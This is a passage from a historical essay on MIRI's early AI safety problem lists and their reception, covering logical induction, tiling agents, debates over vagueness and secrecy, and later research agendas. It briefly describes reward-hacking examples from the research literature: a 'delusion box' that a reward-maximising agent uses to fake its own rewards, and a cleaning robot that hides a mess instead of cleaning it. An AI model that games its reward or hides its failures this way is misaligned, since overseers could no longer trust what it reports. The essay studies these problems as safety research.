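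They also disagreed about how to write a problem list. According to the summary published by MIRI (2014), Steinhardt and Amodei thought a plain-English description was enough, because academics are trained to formalize a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky said he treasured such people when they turned up but would not rely on them. He thought MIRI had to sharpen a problem until it was 50% or 80% solved before handing it to anyone else. Steinhardt returned to the subject the following January, in a conversation summarized by MIRI (2014). He preferred to introduce AI safety to other researchers by pointing to the damage that badly engineered software already does. Muehlhauser had once drafted something similar, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people weren't excited about it.

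### What MIRI got from its problem descriptions

MIRI used its workshops and problem descriptions in 2013 to try to find people to hire, introduce other researchers to the agenda and make progress on the problems. Muehlhauser's review of the year reported success on all three, with reservations about the second.

MIRI expected to hire two workshop participants in the first half of 2014. Nate Soares, who attended a workshop, co-wrote the agenda and was running MIRI by 2016. He had first studied several textbooks from MIRI's list of recommended courses, and Muehlhauser wrote that he could not have attended otherwise. His case suggests that a newcomer may need a syllabus before a list of problems is useful.

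The workshops reached 35 researchers. MIRI received 227 serious applications in the second half of the year and thought 60 of them were promising. Of the 23 applicants who attended, about half were people MIRI had barely known. But the new contacts did less independent work than Muehlhauser had hoped. Only three of the 35 held a faculty position of assistant professor or higher. The top researchers he spoke to complained most often that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or that its lack of clarity made it harder to follow than they were willing to put up with. This fits Yudkowsky's view that outsiders need a sharply stated problem, though they may also have been unwilling to make the effort because they doubted that the problems mattered.

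Muehlhauser had the impression that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all the years before. The earlier research consisted of a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers. He had found earlier academic work related to every problem Yudkowsky had described. He concluded that people could study many of these problems as ordinary logic or computer science, but that researchers who had Friendly AI in mind were more likely to produce something useful for it.

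### Logical uncertainty

Muehlhauser also asked for an ideal theory of logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein explained the problem using a box that contains a complicated machine. You drop in a ball, and it comes out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory can describe your uncertainty about which machine is in the box. But the theory assumes that once you know the machine, you know where the ball will come out, even if working that out would take you a year.

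It was unclear at first what a good theory should achieve. AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, and his colleagues had defined a desirable way to assign starting probabilities to logical statements. Will Sawin and Abram Demski then proved that no program could even approximate it, so researchers would have to give up some of the properties they wanted, but it wasn't clear which ones.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) found a single criterion that implies many of those properties. They treated probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A reasoner meets the criterion if no reasonably fast trading strategy can make unlimited profits at the reasoner's prices while risking only a limited amount.

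Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, for ever larger n, where the digits are too hard to calculate in time. A trader sells it one share for each n. About one share in ten pays out, so the trader gains an average of 20 cents a share, and its profits grow without limit. To meet the criterion, the reasoner has to bring its price down to about 10 cents. Or suppose the reasoner always prices both a statement and its negation at 40 cents. A trader can buy the pair for 80 cents and collect a dollar, so the two prices have to approach a total of one dollar.

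Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. A shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), lists among the criterion's consequences that a reasoner satisfying it places strong trust in its own reasoning. This connects the result to the Löbian obstacle, although a reasoner that trusts its own beliefs is not yet an agent that can safely rewrite itself. The guarantees concern the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to be practical.

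Later researchers have built on the work. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. The framework can give a statement a probability above zero even when a system can prove that no proof of it exists, which is one reason the framework is more than a market in what the system can prove.

### An outside assessment

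Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI's research in 2016 while deciding how much money to give it. MIRI submitted five recent results, four of them on logical uncertainty. Steinhardt, Amodei, Christiano and the machine-learning researcher Christopher Olah were technical advisers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. Dewey, whose summary Muehlhauser had quoted in 2011, now worked for Open Philanthropy and spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

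The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for one paper on how a proof system can reason about itself. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally did not think solving the agenda's problems was crucial for reducing risks from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable systems use deep learning, which strengthens this objection.

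Two of the panel's four advisers had already argued against MIRI's approach in 2013. Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI, tended to be the most optimistic. Only he and Dewey reviewed logical induction, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work but had not yet written up. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. The reviewers were unimpressed, but if MIRI was right about them, they would have been unimpressed either way, so the reviews are weaker evidence about the work than their number suggests.

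Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000. It was unsure of its own verdict and wanted to recognize MIRI's early work in explaining why an AI's values matter. A critic of MIRI then bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that the next evaluation would be no more favorable, and lost. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years.

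### Tiling without proofs

Researchers are still working on tiling, but now mostly for agents that use probabilities. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to such agents, which removes an obstacle but does not show that they would trust their successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched the first basic tiling results for updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation.

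Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole plan at once, including a response to every situation it might face. If the agent's success depends only on what it does, and not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because it could do equally well by acting as the rewritten agent would. Demski and colleagues found this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and has no later self to trust.

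An agent that decides one step at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, suppose it must press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to choose red the other time, it will choose red now and miss the $10. The theorem for this agent assumes that such coordination failures do not occur. Demski and colleagues admitted that the agent then trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good, and they then tried weaker assumptions.

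One of these, roughly, is that the agent can treat its later choice as the best one. Daily Alignment's *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows for some error here and shows that the error carries over to the conclusion without growing. The agent may still prefer to rewrite itself unless the error shrinks to zero as it learns, and the note does not prove that this happens.

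The old dispute also continues. In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's call for help with tiling, a reader asked how important the Löbian obstacle is. The reader would have been more excited about designs that keep the top level of the learning algorithm fixed while everything below it becomes very powerful. In June 2026, a LessWrong post on the safety of AI systems that keep learning linked to Yudkowsky's 2013 post.

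Demski now works on tiling outside MIRI, which has changed direction. In 2016 MIRI added a second agenda, focused on machine learning, and *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) describes a move into policy, including international cooperation to halt AI progress. A commenter asked how confident MIRI was that an organization built for foundational research could make a difference in policy. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares took their case to the general public with a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

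## Judging a problem list: objections, replies and later lists

On 10 December 2011, shortly before he published his list, Muehlhauser answered XiXiDu's question about what the Singularity Institute would have Terence Tao work on. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he named five problems, including how to make an AI care about the external world instead of a reward signal. All five are in *So You Want to Save the World*, so the criticism he got under the video also applies to the post.

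### Vagueness

Multifoliaterose, who had started the taskification thread a year earlier, replied that such problems were far too vague for even the best researchers to make progress on, and gave this as the main reason for not donating. Multifoliaterose thought someone might be able to sharpen the problems, but that Muehlhauser did not seem to realize how much depended on doing so. Multifoliaterose also suspected that the Institute's staff had seen too little technical research to know how hard such general questions are, and expected that conversations with good researchers would mostly persuade them that Friendly AI was intractable.

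Muehlhauser, who posted as lukeprog, agreed that a one-paragraph list in English was unsatisfactory but denied that the problems were too vague. Daniel Dewey, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, and Bill Hibbard had all recently written papers that made progress on giving an AI preferences about the external world. Ring and Orseau, for example, imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. An agent that maximizes reward will use the box to show itself rewards, much as the traffic controller might cut the telephone line to the police, but an agent that seeks knowledge has no use for it, because made-up data cannot teach it anything about the world.

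The delusion box shows that researchers could make progress on at least one of the five problems. But Ring and Orseau had the advantage of AIXI's exact definition of an agent and its reward, which let them work out what different agents would do if given the same box.

In his video, Muehlhauser argued for working outside academic journals by reading out a passage by the physicist Michael Nielsen about the Polymath Project. The mathematician Tim Gowers began the project in January 2009 by posting a hard problem on his blog and inviting anyone to help. Nobody commented for seven hours. Then Jozsef Solymosi suggested an easier variant, a high-school teacher joined in fifteen minutes later, and Tao followed three minutes after that. After 37 days and 800 comments from 27 people, Gowers was confident that they had solved the problem and a harder one too. The story also supports multifoliaterose's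 point, since strangers could suggest easier variants within hours only because they all knew exactly what the original problem was.

Dario Amodei had made a similar complaint that May, when he joined the conversation between Karnofsky and Tallinn. He found the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that he thought they most likely wouldn't apply to what actually happened. In 2016 he published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Christopher Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. "Concrete Problems" illustrates its problems with an imaginary cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees it. Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano also advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI that year.

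"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested experiments for each problem. To study unwanted side effects, a researcher could train an agent to move a block through a room full of vases without telling it that the vases matter. The researcher would rearrange the room each time to test whether the agent had learned to avoid breaking things or had only memorized a route. For agents that cheat to get their reward, the paper proposed more realistic versions of the delusion box. The paper and Muehlhauser's list drew on the same literature, but this does not show that the paper was based on his list. Such concrete experiments also have a drawback, because researchers may learn little about a machine far more intelligent than people from an agent that avoids vases in a toy room.

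Muehlhauser tried to make his strategy questions more definite too. *Project guide*, which he wrote with Grace, took one question, how an AI that outperforms people at all mental work might gain influence over the world, and explained who should study it and where they could publish. In 2014 he was planning short proposals for several hundred doctoral theses and long papers. A few would run three to five pages, and the others would be two sentences each until a promising person asked for more.

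Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, took a quicker approach in its *List of multipolar research projects*, which covers futures in which no single AI or group dominates. The list marks some projects as "concrete", such as a survey of experts on whether advanced AI will come from the military, business or academia, but not others, such as the future of democracy in such a world. It refers readers to Muehlhauser's strategy questions for more ideas.

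### Danger and secrecy

XiXiDu raised a different objection to the draft of Muehlhauser's post. Progress on many of the problems also seemed to make unfriendly AI more likely, since anyone could use an ideal approximation of Bayesian reasoning to build whatever AI they liked. Someone, apparently Muehlhauser, replied that this was true of several of the architecture problems and called it "kind of a shitty situation". In the finished post, Muehlhauser went further and wrote that most of the work on architectures would make unfriendly AI in particular easier to build. He defended the work on the grounds that nobody could build a Friendly AI without it, so if nobody did it, only unfriendly AI would be possible.

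This shows that someone must eventually do the work, but not that they should do it early or publicly. Suppose a careless team needs only an architecture, which takes ten years to invent, while a careful team also needs safe goals, which take eight. If both teams start now and the careful team works on both problems at the same time, both teams finish in year ten. If someone publishes the architecture in year five, the careless team can switch on its AI at once, while the careful team needs three more years.

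A LessWrong contributor who often wrote about strategy put a similar argument to Muehlhauser in 2013. The contributor also worried that mathematicians whom MIRI attracted would become interested in the problems for their own sake and drift into making AI more capable, and asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided that the work was too dangerous. Muehlhauser asked whether an AI built with 120 points of safety effort wasn't better than one built with 40. The contributor was not sure, because an AI with almost the right goals might cause suffering, whereas one indifferent to people might merely replace them with paperclips. Muehlhauser agreed that the question needed more analysis, but thought it might be unwise to discuss it in detail in public.

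In his 2012 proposal for a document on open problems, Muehlhauser wrote that the Institute should keep much of its technical agenda secret, for the same reasons one might hide the DNA sequence of a synthetic supervirus, but that other parts were safe to share with a broad research community. One reader was uncomfortable with this and later asked whether MIRI had changed its policy and could point to anything it had once withheld. If not, the reader asked which other Friendly AI organizations accepted donations and did not censor their research.

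An obvious weakness of the comparison with a virus is that a virologist can usually say what a DNA sequence would let someone make, but in 2012 nobody could say how much a theory of logical uncertainty would help a careless AI project. Secrecy also made the Institute harder to judge. A commenter called bryjnar pointed out under the video that the Institute needed people to take it seriously to attract money and researchers, but might be unable to release the work that would convince them. Another commenter suggested that it be rigorous about whatever it could publish, to give outsiders some reason to trust the rest. Muehlhauser doubted that most of the research was too dangerous to release, since otherwise he would not be writing a public list.

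XiXiDu predicted that outsiders would never see much more of the Institute's work. This was wrong for several years, while MIRI published its papers on tiling and logical induction, but in 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private by default. When a research agenda is partly secret, readers can't tell whether a problem is missing because nobody thought of it or because somebody considered it dangerous.

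In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks co-wrote a list that addresses the danger in each entry, with a section on how far progress on the problem would also make AI more capable in general. For example, an AI can become more truthful by learning more facts, which also makes it more powerful. The list therefore recommends work on honesty, meaning that an AI asserts only what it holds to be true, however little it knows. Even this has some risk, because a method for detecting lies might uncover knowledge hidden in a model and help people get more advanced work out of it.

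This filter would have removed most of Muehlhauser's section on architectures. He thought safety researchers would have to help invent the kind of AI they wanted to make safe. By 2022 large companies were building capable AI anyway, so it made more sense to leave general progress to them. The 2022 list resembles Muehlhauser's in form, but it grew out of "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", a 2021 paper by Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt.

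### What to include and what to put first

Another reader of the draft asked why political problems seemed to be missing. Muehlhauser had included questions about governments and arms races, but he mostly treated politics as something that safety researchers would have to cope with. XiXiDu replied that the more basic problem was that a small group hoped to build a machine that would decide everyone's future and had not asked for anyone's consent. XiXiDu thought that if the public ever believed this, the group's members would be lucky to end up in prison. Someone else thought people were more likely to laugh. Muehlhauser asked whether an AI should consult the values of all humans or only some, but he did not ask who has the right to switch it on.

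His next list, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), came out that April and has 25 questions, all about strategy. The first twelve are the post's twelve strategy questions in the same order, and the thirteenth is the one about whether a development team would be altruistic. Many of the others came from a workshop held after the 2011 Singularity Summit. They include how much a Friendly AI team must spend on security and how to stabilize the world so that people can work slowly. Muehlhauser listed the questions "in no particular order" and asked readers to pick the three to five that looked easiest to make progress on. One reader chose five, among them "Which interventions should we prioritize?", and wished each question had been posted as a separate comment for people to vote on.

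A vote would not have settled much, because people ranked the questions according to the plan they favored. *AI Risk & Opportunity* includes the question of whether any kind of Oracle AI is safe and feasible. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that anyone would finish a Friendly AI in time. He wanted to steer the first powerful AIs toward answering questions instead of acting, and that plan makes the question urgent. Wei Dai, another contributor to the discussion, thought an Oracle would be much easier to turn into an unfriendly AI than into a Friendly one, so he considered it dangerous to push for Oracles unless people did so in secret and could keep it secret.

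By 2013 the complaint was that MIRI had focused on the wrong problems on the list. The contributor who had warned about careless teams could not understand why MIRI held workshops on mathematics but made almost no effort to interest people in strategy. Muehlhauser answered that most of MIRI's publications were about strategy and that it paid Carl Shulman to work almost entirely on strategy. He also expected MIRI to answer strategic questions through the mathematics, such as how hard Friendly AI is and which parts MIRI could give to outsiders. When asked what MIRI had learned about strategy from the workshops, he wrote, "Very little so far; we haven't been doing this for long."

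Muehlhauser thought new strategic ideas took a lot of work to produce. Nick Bostrom had spent years on a book about superintelligence, and Muehlhauser was not sure it contained any that insiders didn't already know. Yudkowsky and Shulman had known some of the arguments for more than five years without anyone writing them down. The contributor found this crazy, and Muehlhauser replied that he had tried many ways of getting them to write faster. The unpublished arguments weaken Muehlhauser's case for the mathematics. If outsiders could not contribute because the existing arguments were unpublished, publishing them was the obvious way to get more people working on strategy, even if insiders learned nothing new.

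Strategy took up more of the lists published in 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that was about to award research grants, published *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which covers economics, law, forecasting and policy as well as computer science. One question is how far ahead anyone can predict that an industry will be largely automated, with suggested answers ranging from 20 years to "not at all". The institute thanked Muehlhauser for "his list of potential strategic research projects" and Soares and MIRI for their agenda. The acknowledgment is clear evidence of Muehlhauser's influence, though apparently through his later strategy list, not the 2011 post. In a companion document on research priorities, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark listed him among the people who had given them valuable feedback.

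Later lists also began to rank their questions. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open Research Questions* gives them priority scores, such as 8 out of 10 for work on ethical views that put preventing suffering first. A reader with other values would score that differently. The 2022 list rates problems from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and includes common criticisms of each. All four of its alignment problems get the top mark for importance and neglectedness, so their ratings differ only in tractability. Teaching AI to do moral philosophy has the lowest tractability rating, a one, and the entry for current research on it is "Nothing." Barnard and Robertson, in *AI governance and strategy*, chose the questions that seemed most important to Nathan Barnard, and drew on other people's lists to get closer to a consensus. All three lists resemble Muehlhauser's strategy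 section, but none shows a direct debt to it.

### Choosing a problem or finding one

Ratings help newcomers only if they should be choosing from a list at all. One commenter described Muehlhauser's draft as a step toward answering what the most important problems in your field are and why you aren't working on them. The question comes from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask it of colleagues at Bell Labs. In a 1986 talk, he said he did not count a problem as important unless someone had a reasonable way to attack it, which ruled out time travel and teleportation. A list can state what would follow from solving a problem, but whether a reader has a way to attack it depends partly on the reader.

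MIRI later described its ideal researcher as someone who can think about a thorny philosophical problem and break off parts to formalize, and such a person hardly needs a list. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2024 that the field had drifted from the problems that mattered toward ones on which people could easily make progress. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, had more faith in lists. In 2022 he began publishing "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", which graded problems by difficulty to help beginners choose where to start. His subject suits this approach because a beginner can run an experiment on a small model and see the result.

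The evidence on what readers of the early lists did next is anecdotal. Muehlhauser reported in 2014 that he had pointed the mathematician Nik Weaver to the work on tiling, and that Weaver "just ran with it" although he had not known MIRI before. But Weaver was an established mathematician and had been given one carefully stated problem. Muehlhauser also quoted an email from a first-year mathematics student who wanted to work on Friendly AI theory but wondered whether another job would suit them better. A reader of the draft suggested that students ask which features of human psychology other possible minds would lack, a question small enough for a term paper.

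Two lists published in 2025 were accompanied by funding. In February, Open Philanthropy described 21 areas of technical safety research, marked the ones it particularly wanted to fund and offered about $40 million. Applicants could start with a 300-word summary. That summer, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, whose agenda groups problems by discipline, from complexity theory and cryptography to economics and cognitive science. Economists can therefore find the problems in their field directly, which Muehlhauser's three groups did not allow. Both lists have a similar purpose to his, but much of their content concerns kinds of language models that did not exist in 2011. Funding gives applicants a reason to choose a listed problem even if they have a better idea. The Future of Life Institute had foreseen this in 2015 and asked potential applicants not to be discouraged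 if their topic was missing.

AI systems now work through public lists of mathematical problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI published the papers, in 372 groups, in October 2026 after giving a model about 4,000 problems. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. A month earlier, Tao had warned that good open problems might become scarce (quoted in Willison, 2026). Even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first, and Tao feared that researchers would stop sharing promising directions. People who publish alignment problems have less reason to mind if an AI solves them first. Muehlhauser said in 2011 that the Institute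 should close and hand over its resources if others did its work better. But OpenAI's results are in mathematics, where a proof can be checked. An AI could attempt a theorem about tiling agents in the same way, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a solution to value extrapolation before an AI could attempt it like that.
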